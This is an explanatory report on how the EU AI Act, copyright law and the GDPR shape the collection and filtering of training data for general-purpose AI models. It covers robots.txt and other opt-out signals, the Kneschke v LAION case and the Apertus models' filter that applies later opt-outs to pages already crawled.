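# How the EU AI Act and the GDPR shape the training data of general-purpose AI models

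## The legal duties and the stages of a training-data pipeline

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. Developers train them on very large collections of text, images and other material, much of it copied from the public web. This material includes copyrighted works and details about living people. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers to have a copyright policy, keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Copyright law determines when a provider may copy protected works without permission, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits the use of personal data.

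The AI Act's duties on training data concern policies and disclosure. Whether a particular use of data is lawful depends on copyright law and the GDPR, which national courts and data protection authorities apply. A provider could therefore publish an accurate summary of its training data and still lose a copyright case over works in that data.

### From web page to trained model

Training text passes through a series of steps called a pipeline, which starts with acquisition. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, collect raw text. Nobody has to label this text by hand, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Some providers run their own crawlers, and many use third-party datasets, which someone else collected. The best known is Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web snapshots. The web is rarely the only source. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized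 language model, also lists code repositories, PDF documents and synthetic data, which is text that other AI models wrote.

Extraction turns a web page into plain text. The raw file of a crawled page contains menus, advertisements and formatting code as well as the article or post. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, extracted its text from the raw files because the ready-made version still contained menu text. Extraction can also remove legal information. Some rightsholders put a notice against AI training in a page's hidden code, so a developer who wants to honour the notice has to read it before discarding the code.

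Developers then filter for quality. Simple rules come first because they need little computing power. Software identifies the language and discards pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. A trained classifier then scores what remains. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 hand-labelled Chinese samples to obtain quality labels for its corpus. It also used a much smaller model to filter by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Such filters ignore who owns a text, and they probably favour professional writing, such as journalism and books, whose owners are among the most likely to object.

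Many web pages are copies of other pages, and deduplication removes the repeats. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English dataset that draws on Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Its developers computed a digital fingerprint of every document and kept one copy per fingerprint, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

A fingerprint catches only exact copies. To find near-copies, developers commonly use MinHash, which breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words and computes a set of numbers from them. Documents with many sequences in common will probably share some of these numbers. The pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* uses five-word sequences and 14 groups of eight numbers, and it treats two documents as possible duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If *s* is the share of sequences that the two have in common, the chance of a match is 1 −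 (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 92% at 80% overlap and about 5% at 50% overlap. The pipeline will therefore usually remove a lightly edited copy of a news story but keep a story that quotes long passages from another.

Deduplication saves computing time and limits memorisation, which is when a model stores training text and can reproduce it word for word or nearly so. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) gives both reasons, and Ruyi2's developers also removed repeated passages from otherwise different documents. *Decouple Searching from Training* acknowledges the argument that deduplicating across a whole corpus discards many high-quality samples, but accepts the loss because web data is so plentiful.

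Developers also remove training data for reasons unrelated to quality. Redaction means deleting personal details from training text or replacing them with a placeholder, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* widened its detector to cover identity markers from more of the world. Developers can also exclude whole websites. After deduplication, *CuraWeb* used a blocklist of spam and adult domains to remove about 2.3 billion of the remaining 41.4 billion documents. The order of these steps varies, and the Turkish pipeline masks personal data before it removes near-copies.

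Mixing determines how much of each source the model is trained on. The Ruyi2 developers gave each source a weight and deliberately repeated the text they rated most highly, which must partly undo deduplication. The AI company Hugging Face trained its small open model SmolLM3 on 11.2 trillion tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) and changed the proportions of web text, mathematics and code over three stages.

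During training, software adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that determine its output, as the model processes the tokens. Developers first train the model on the large mixture, a step called pre-training, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets such as example conversations. Removing one document's influence from a finished model is difficult, so a provider that wants to exclude something has good reason to do so before training. A developer that keeps no record of its sources and filters along the way will struggle to reconstruct them for the documentation, which is nominally the last stage.

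### What Article 53 requires

Article 53(1) of the AI Act contains four duties, (a) to (d), and the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as of July 2026. Points (a) and (b) concern documents for a limited readership. Under (a), a provider must write technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and keep it up to date. The provider must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including where the data came from and how the provider selected it, cleaned it and checked for unsuitable sources.

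Under (b), the provider must give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. This documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the type and provenance of the training data, and the curation methods, among the documentation's contents.

Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". An opt-out, which the law calls a reservation of rights, is a rightsholder's machine-readable notice that others may not use its works for automated analysis.

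Point (d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning and all types of data, protected or not. It need not list individual works or reveal the exact mix of sources, so outsiders will usually learn little about the mixing stage.

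### Who counts as a provider

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality", which a company cannot easily measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rough test. A model presumably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this test can still fall outside the rules if it lacks generality. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is excluded even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

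The threshold is low by current standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. SmolLM3, a model small enough to run on a laptop, has about 3 billion parameters, so its 11.2 trillion training tokens imply roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the threshold. Above a second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, its category for risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of such models have extra duties on safety and cybersecurity.

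Placing a model on the market includes offering it through an online interface, as a download or inside an app, whether or not users pay and wherever the provider is based. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) adds that the copyright-policy duty applies wherever the training took place, as long as the model reaches the EU market. Copyright is territorial, however, so even when a provider is bound by the policy duty, a court in a member state may find no infringement if all the copying happened elsewhere in the world.

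Most companies that adapt someone else's model do not take on a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and even then its duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level. In practice, the duties fall on the companies that carry out the large pre-training runs, which also have the most control over the data.

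Providers are exempt from points (a) and (b) if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. Such providers from outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. Points (c) and (d) still apply, since a model's parameters reveal little about its training data or how the provider dealt with copyright. None of these exemptions covers models with systemic risk.

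The guidelines interpret "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to obtain a separate licence, as Meta's Llama licences have done. A model is also not exempt if its provider charges for access.

### When copying is lawful

Copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's consent. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone may copy works for this purpose, including commercially, if they have lawful access to the works and the rightsholder has not opted out "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for online content. They may keep the copies for as long as the mining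 requires. A separate exception in Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

Rightsholders and providers dispute which notices count as an appropriate opt-out from the text and data mining exception, and courts are still working out whether the exception covers a model that can reproduce the works it was trained on. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act refers to the opt-out, which suggests that the legislature expected providers to rely on the exception, but the Act does not widen it.

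### Personal data under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, email addresses, and even a forum post from which a reader could work out who wrote it. Publishing the information does not remove the protection. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but replacing a name with a code that someone can reverse only pseudonymises the data, which remains personal for whoever can reverse the code.

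Processing covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including collecting, storing, filtering and deleting it. A provider that crawls the web is therefore processing personal data from the first step of its pipeline, before any redaction. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and the person the data is about is the data subject.

Under the GDPR, a controller needs one of six legal bases to process personal data. One is consent, which a provider can hardly collect from everyone who appears in billions of web pages. The usual candidate is legitimate interest, which does not require consent. The controller has to identify the interest, show that it could not reasonably achieve the same result with less intrusion, and weigh the interest against the effects on the people concerned, whose rights must not override it. Stricter rules apply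 to special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, all of which are common in ordinary web text.

Other GDPR rules also affect pipeline design. Data minimisation limits controllers to the personal data that their purpose requires, which gives them a reason to filter and redact. Controllers must also tell people about the processing, and people can ask for access to their data, object to its use or request its erasure. Deleting a record from a dataset is fairly simple, but it is much less clear how far the right to erasure applies to a model already trained on that record.

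### The legal force of the Act, the guidelines, the template and the Code

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds providers directly in every member state. The Copyright Directive works through national laws, which can differ in detail. The European Commission's guidelines do not bind providers or courts, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should expect to have to justify doing so.

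The template has a stronger legal basis because Article 53 itself requires the summary to follow it. A provider may add information but must use the template's format. The accompanying explanatory notice is guidance on how to complete the template.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it. Its chapters cover Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate for demonstrating compliance (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was not among them, and xAI had signed only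 the Safety and Security chapter.

A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The guidelines suggest comparing its measures with those in the Code. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information, according to the guidelines. The Code is meant as a stopgap until European standards bodies produce harmonised standards. These will carry more weight because a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply, to the extent that the standards cover its duties.

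The Copyright chapter contains five measures:

1. Signatories write a single copyright policy for their models on the EU market, put it into practice and assign responsibility for it within the organisation.
2. Their crawlers do not circumvent paywalls or similar barriers, and they skip websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.
3. Their crawlers obey robots.txt, a text file on a website that tells named crawlers which pages they may fetch, and other recognised machine-readable opt-outs.
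4. Signatories use proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms (or, for open-source models, warn users against them).
5. They name a contact point for rightsholders and handle substantiated complaints within a reasonable time.

Measures 2 and 3 apply when a signatory crawls the web or has someone else crawl it on its behalf. The chapter has no equivalent commitment for third-party datasets such as Common Crawl, although copyright law still applies to them. This gap is considerable because many pipelines start from such datasets. The chapter also states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

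### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

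Article 111 of the Act gives providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Even then, under the guidelines, a provider need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data where this is impossible, where information about the data is missing or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. It must, however, use its copyright policy and public summary to disclose and justify the gap. Providers of these older models may well respond to the duties more by explaining their data than by changing it.

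According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose AI model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it can also fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. It takes commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. The maximum fine under the GDPR is higher, at 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, and national data protection authorities impose it.

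The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the summary template properly, but the European Commission rules out work-by-work checks of whether particular content was used in training. Rightsholders who suspect infringement must pursue it themselves and can use the summary as a starting point.

| Duty | Pipeline stages | Effect on the provider's work |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a): technical documentation | All stages, from acquisition to training | Record the origin, selection and cleaning of data for the AI Office |
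| Article 53(1)(b): information for companies building on the model | Documenting, with records from acquisition and filtering | Describe the type, provenance and curation of data |
| Article 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Mainly acquisition and removal; safeguards on output after training | Identify and respect opt-outs |
| Article 53(1)(d): public summary | Documenting, with records from acquisition, removal and training | Publish the main sources and relevant processing steps on the template |
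| Copyright law: text and data mining exception | Acquisition and any later stage that makes copies | Copy only lawfully accessible works without an opt-out, or obtain permission |
| GDPR: legal basis and data minimisation | Every stage that handles personal data | Justify the processing; exclude or redact unnecessary personal data |
| GDPR: information and individual rights | Acquisition, removal and training | Inform people and respond to access requests, objections and erasure requests |

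## Robots.txt and the dispute over which opt-outs count

A crawler can respect an opt-out only if its developers have programmed it to recognize the form the opt-out takes. Rightsholders use many forms, from a line in a website's robots.txt file to a sentence in its terms of use, and EU law doesn't list which ones are valid. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to following robots.txt, but leaves most other forms to talks that had produced no agreement by October 2026.

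### Measure 1.3 of the Code

In Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter, signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. RFC 9309 is a 2022 specification by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The commitment extends to later versions if the IETF shows that AI providers and content owners can implement them.

Signatories also commit to respecting other appropriate machine-readable protocols. A protocol qualifies if an international or European standards body has adopted it. Otherwise, it must be state of the art, technically feasible and widely used by rightsholders, and the parties must have generally agreed on it in discussions at EU level.

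Website owners can block a crawler by name only if they know the name. Signatories to the Code therefore have to publish information about their crawlers and how these handle robots.txt, and let rightsholders receive automatic updates, for example through a web feed. The Code encourages, but does not require, signatories that also run a search engine to ensure that opting out of training does not harm a site's search listing.

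Measure 1.3 concerns the moment of crawling, so as worded it does not require signatories to go back through older data when a website opts out later. Under copyright law, rightsholders can still opt out in any other appropriate manner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares five national laws and shows that what counts as appropriate varies between countries. Germany recognises an opt-out for online works only if it is machine-readable, Poland requires metadata as well, and the Slovak provision does not mention form.

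### A robots.txt file, line by line

A robots.txt file sits at a fixed address on a website and consists of groups of rules. Each group starts with the name of a crawler. A short file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /admin/
```

The first group is for GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. Every path on the site begins with a slash, so `Disallow: /` blocks GPTBot from the whole site. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, may fetch everything outside the `/photos/` folder. It may also fetch the press photos inside that folder, because under RFC 9309 the longer, more specific rule takes precedence.

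The asterisk stands for every crawler the file does not name. These crawlers may fetch the whole site except `/admin/`. A crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group, so CCBot may fetch `/admin/` too, which the owner may not have intended. Anthropic's ClaudeBot has no group here, so it may fetch almost everything closed to GPTBot.

The `Content-Signal` line follows a format that the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. It covers how pages may be used after a crawler has fetched them, and here it permits search but not AI training. RFC 9309 does not define such lines and lets crawlers ignore them.

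An owner who wants to keep out every AI developer has to list all their crawlers and add new ones as they appear. Blocking all crawlers with an asterisk would be simpler, but it would also shut out search engines. Among sites that opt out by naming crawlers, Lawenda found that between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) name only one operator's crawlers. Only 18% of the Hungarian sites and 53% of the Polish ones also block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. A developer whose own crawler is blocked may therefore still obtain many of these pages from Common Crawl.

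In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient as an opt-out because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. In a case about a search engine, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable opt-out.

Robots.txt cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. According to a workshop report that the RFC Editor published in April 2026, AI companies have not coordinated their use of robots.txt, and their crawlers vary considerably in how they treat it. Measure 1.3 should narrow these differences among signatories.

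### Signals on the website and signals in the file

Robots.txt is a location-based signal that covers the addresses on one website, regardless of who owns the works there. A photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's website cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt, and the photographer's own robots.txt has no effect on that copy. A signal inside the image file would stay with copies of the picture unless someone removed it.

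The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), which French publishers developed, can work in both ways. A website can declare a reservation in a dedicated file, in the technical header sent with a page or in a tag in the page's code. Publishers can also embed the reservation in PDF files and EPUB books and add a link to licensing terms, according to a document on the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. A TDMRep reservation applies to text and data mining in general, so owners don't have to track crawlers' names. But few websites use it. Across 3.4 million sites in the five countries, Lawenda found TDMRep files with an opt-out on between 1 and 173 domains per country.

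The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) protocol attaches the signal to the file. It adds a statement about training and data mining to Content Credentials, a signed record of where an image, video or other file came from. Photographers and picture agencies can instead use the simpler "Data Mining" field in the photo metadata standard maintained by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

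A drawback of file-based signals is that a crawler usually has to download a file before it can read the metadata inside. By the time it finds an opt-out, it has already made a copy, which the provider must then discard.

The IETF has tried to separate the meaning of a signal from the place where it appears. In January 2025 it chartered a working group on AI preferences to define a shared vocabulary and ways to attach it to content, including through robots.txt. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) describes how the group missed its August 2025 target. This is a participant's account, since Keller edits the vocabulary draft and wrote the proposal on which it is based.

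Publishers wanted a category for material that a finished model reads when it answers a question, because AI summaries can replace a visit to their sites. AI developers opposed this, and public interest groups worried about users' rights. Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while opting out of AI uses, but companies that run both search engines and AI models replied that search now depends too heavily on AI to separate the two. Members also disagreed about a general category covering all text and data mining. Some feared that the EU would give the finished standard legal force, citing the reference in Measure 1.3 to future versions of robots.txt.

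By the end of 2025 the chairs had cut the draft to two categories, one for training foundation models and one for something close to traditional search, but neither had consensus. Cloudflare had launched Content Signals with three categories (search, AI input and AI training), and a group consisting mainly of US publishers had released Really Simple Licensing, a protocol that also lets websites state a price. Cloudflare can spread its vocabulary quickly because so many websites use its network, and Keller expects the vocabulary to become a de facto standard.

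### Kneschke v LAION

Many rightsholders have written their opt-outs in ordinary language. German courts have considered whether this is enough in a case brought by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets for AI training. In 2021, LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo agency's website to check whether the image matched its description. The resulting dataset, LAION-5B, contains links and descriptions for 5.85 billion images but not the images themselves. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the agency's terms and the website's source code prohibited the use of "automated programs" to scrape or download content.

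The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on the exception for scientific research, from which rightsholders cannot opt out, and did not decide whether the general text and data mining exception applied. But it remarked in passing that an opt-out in ordinary language might be machine-readable. It pointed to the AI Act's reference to "state-of-the-art technologies", which include AI systems that can understand text.

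The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais objected that this view contradicts Recital 18 of the Copyright Directive. The recital is ambiguous because it requires opt-outs for online content to be machine-readable, yet gives a website's terms and conditions as an example.

Kneschke appealed, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled against him on 10 December 2025. The court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), gives two independent grounds. The general exception covered the download because the agency's opt-out was not machine-readable. The research exception also covered it because building the dataset was itself applied research. This exception applied even though commercial developers could also use the dataset, because no company had decisive influence over LAION.

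On the first ground, the judges held that a machine must be able to interpret the opt-out in an automated process, not just capture its text (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The court left open which technologies pass this test, and mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. It agreed with Kneschke on one point, that the agency's opt-out would have counted as his own if its form had been valid.

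Commercial providers generally cannot use the research exception, so whether an opt-out binds them depends on whether it is machine-readable. The ruling favours them, but perhaps only for older copying, because it concerned a download in 2021, when a crawler could not easily have interpreted a website's terms. Today a language model can read a terms page with little computation, and one reading may cover thousands of pages on the same site. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, LAION argued on appeal that an opt-out is machine-readable only if software can find, understand and classify it without risk of error. A ban on "automated programs" could fail this test even with a modern model, because it does not mention data mining and might also cover search engines.

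Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* describes the hearing. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction under copyright law, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one image with one caption is not data mining, which requires large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. Koch said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which could delay the outcome considerably. According to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), the decision is due on 17 December 2026.

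The dispute over opt-outs in terms of use affects few websites. Lawenda estimates that less than 0.1% of reachable sites in each of the five countries have them. But counting websites understates how much content the dispute could affect, because a single picture agency can hold millions of photographs.

### The Commission's attempt to agree a list

The European Commission consulted on opt-out protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, workshops would follow, and the Commission would then publish a list of agreed protocols and review it at least every two years. The Commission would expect signatories and other providers covered by the AI Act to respect the listed protocols.

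In addition to robots.txt, the Commission started with seven candidates from a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office. Keller reports that two of them, ai.txt and the Do Not Train registry, had been discontinued after their developer, Spawning, apparently ceased operations in summer 2025. Two others, JPEG Trust and the Open Rights Data Exchange, were not working opt-out mechanisms. A fifth, TDM·AI, was still in development and relied on other standards for its vocabulary. This left only TDMRep and the metadata statements that CAWG now maintains. Content Signals was not among the seven because Cloudflare launched it after the study appeared.

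The first workshop, on 2 June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. *Copyright & AI* (De Champris, 2026), a post on the blog of the technology lobby group CCIA, criticises both the candidates and the process. According to the post, the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, so AI developers were underrepresented. If this is true, the complaint has some legal weight, because Measure 1.3 requires an inclusive process involving AI providers.

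CCIA objects on technical grounds that metadata is an unreliable basis for opt-outs, because anyone can alter it, websites routinely strip it from uploaded files, and it does not prove who owns a work. De Champris also rejects TDMRep as redundant and points out that a community group at the W3C, the web's main standards body, produced it, and that it is not a formal W3C standard. Bitkom (2026), the German technology industry's association, objects that a narrow set of stakeholders governs TDMRep. CCIA wants the Commission to leave standard-setting to bodies such as the IETF. That would leave robots.txt as the only agreed signal for some time, because the IETF group had stalled, partly over AI developers' opposition to the broader categories that publishers wanted.

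Rightsholders disagree about which other opt-out signals the Commission should recognise. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wants it to recognise IPTC metadata alongside robots.txt and TDMRep, because agencies have used this metadata for more than 20 years and it stays with an image when a customer publishes it. The performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS objects to both website signals and file metadata, because a musician or actor often controls neither the website that hosts a recording nor the file itself, and so has nowhere to put an opt-out.

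A central registry of works whose owners have opted out could help with this problem. Software can compute a digital fingerprint from the content of a recording or image, and developers could check it against the registry. The opt-out would then still work if the metadata were lost, and the rightsholder would not need access to any website. A study for the Commission found that such a registry could be useful and that existing opt-outs are often fragmented and ineffective, according to Pinsent Masons. However, providers would have to check enormous numbers of files, and somebody would have to verify that the people registering works own them.

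Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), the non-profit's October submission to a wider Commission consultation on copyright, supports an EU registry and an agreed standard. Creative Commons shares some concerns with each side, complaining that AI companies do not respect robots.txt and that developers struggle to determine a work's copyright status and comply with the many opt-out mechanisms. It also wants a broader research exception.

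The wider consultation could lead to changes in the law itself. In March 2026 the European Parliament called the existing framework insufficient for generative AI. The Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was reviewing the Copyright Directive, including the text and data mining exceptions. In *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026), CCIA Europe asks the Commission to keep the current exceptions.

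Lawenda notes that the Commission had still not published a list of protocols by October 2026. Signatories can therefore be sure only that they must follow robots.txt. Ignoring other signals would be risky, because a court could find that TDMRep or a metadata field is a valid opt-out even if the Commission has not listed it.

### Who sets the signal

The directive refers to works whose use "has not been expressly reserved by their rightsholders". But a company that hosts or builds websites often writes the opt-out for its customers. In a study published in November 2026, Lawenda measured how often this happens.

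The study used the domains under the German, Polish, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian country endings that appeared in Common Crawl between July and September 2026, with some additional sources for Poland. Lawenda crawled them in October, and 3,445,751 sites responded. A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt blocked a named generative-AI crawler from the whole site, or if the site carried a signal such as `ai-train=no`, a TDMRep reservation or a written statement in certain files. Lawenda then compared each robots.txt with the templates of known platforms and looked for identical files on different sites. As a check, a language model labelled 300 sites without access to the results, and its labels matched the study's on whether there was an opt-out for 299 of them.

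Opt-outs were rare, from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. Their frequency depended heavily on whether a platform had switched them on in advance:

| Platform | Setting | Share of the platform's sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
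| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19% |

Such defaults accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Shoptet alone accounted for most of the difference. Archived copies of 25 shops suggest that it introduced its opt-out line between mid-August and mid-September 2026. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%, so Shoptet's update probably more than quadrupled the rate within weeks.

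These figures somewhat overstate the role of defaults, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear in lists made from its data. Lawenda therefore drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry. In this sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Platform defaults made up 30% of the opt-outs in the sample, compared with 71% on the list. Files written for a single site made up 47%, although software probably generated many of those too. The other countries' registries do not publish their domain lists, so the size of the error there is unknown.

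It is legally unsettled whether a default counts as the rightsholder's choice. The Hamburg appeal court's ruling offers some support for counting it, because the court attributed the picture agency's opt-out to the photographer. But the agency had a contract to license his pictures, and a shop platform usually has no such role. The shop may not own the rights to its product photos either, since these often come from manufacturers. A court might accept the default if the platform's terms clearly told shop owners about the setting and authorised the platform to opt out for them. It would be less likely to do so if an owner had never heard of the setting.

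Crawler operators still have practical reasons to respect defaults. A crawler's operator cannot tell whether a site owner chose a line in robots.txt or never noticed it, and Measure 1.3 makes no exception for defaults that block a crawler by name. Whether the measure covers Shoptet's line is less certain, because the line is a Content Signal, a format that falls outside RFC 9309 and that the Commission has not listed. Content Signals are the main form of opt-out on 81% of the Czech sites that opt out and 75% of the Slovak ones, so a signatory that followed only RFC 9309 could miss most of the opt-outs on both lists.

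Providers that respect platforms' default opt-outs probably lose a modest amount of data in the large languages. Most of these sites are small shops, while the popular sites that developers are more likely to want often decide for themselves whether to opt out. Sites in a ranking of the most popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones, and 31% of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000 did so. A platform's default could matter more in Czech or Slovak, where there is less text.

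Platforms could ask every new customer whether to opt out, as Cloudflare has done since July 2025 for blocking AI crawlers on its network. The answer would give a court better evidence of the owner's intention than a preselected setting. Asking would probably produce fewer opt-outs than an opt-out default, but more than a setting that owners have to find for themselves.

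## Apertus: removing websites that opted out after they were crawled

Apertus is a family of open language models from Switzerland. ETH Zurich, the technical university EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the first version in September 2025, in two sizes with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens of public data in more than 1,800 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They also published the training code and the data preparation scripts, so outsiders can check how the developers handled opt-outs.

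Apertus came out a month after the AI Act's duties began to apply, so it does not get the extra time that the Act gives older models. Training the larger model took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the threshold for general-purpose models and below the one for systemic risk. The open licence probably exempts the developers from two of the four duties in Article 53, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

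### Old pages, new opt-outs

Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt when it fetches a page, but the page stays in the archive even if the owner opts out years later. Late opt-outs are common because few owners had a reason to block AI crawlers before chatbots became popular. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) examines old robots.txt files from the websites that contribute the most opted-out pages. These sites began blocking OpenAI's crawler in mid-2023, and by mid-2024 they were also blocking several other large technology companies.

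Apertus draws heavily on FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset made from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. Both combine many snapshots of the web, so they contain pages from sites that have since opted out. The Apertus developers decided to apply the newer opt-outs to the older pages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe the filter, which works as follows:

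1. The developers ranked web domains by the amount of text they contribute to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and selected the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
2. They requested each domain's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025. Some domains were on both lists and others were offline, so they obtained fewer than two million files.
3. They looked in each file for rules against 11 AI crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, or against all crawlers. A block against any one of these counted as an opt-out.
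4. They removed what the file blocked from all the web data of 2013 to 2024, including the mathematical datasets.
5. They kept the text if they had no robots.txt file for the domain. This covers sites that were offline, and also the many small sites outside the two lists.

The third step is stricter than Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice, which requires a crawler to obey only the rules that apply to it. The Apertus filter treats a block against one AI company as an objection to AI training in general, which is a reasonable guess about what most website owners want.

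The choice makes a large difference to how much the filter removes. In a count of blocked English documents by Hernández-Cano and colleagues, GPTBot was blocked for 82% of them, CCBot for 64% and ClaudeBot for 44%. A developer that honoured only blocks against ClaudeBot would therefore have removed less than half as many documents. (The count covers far less text than the filter removed overall, so it probably comes from a sample, and only the proportions are useful.)

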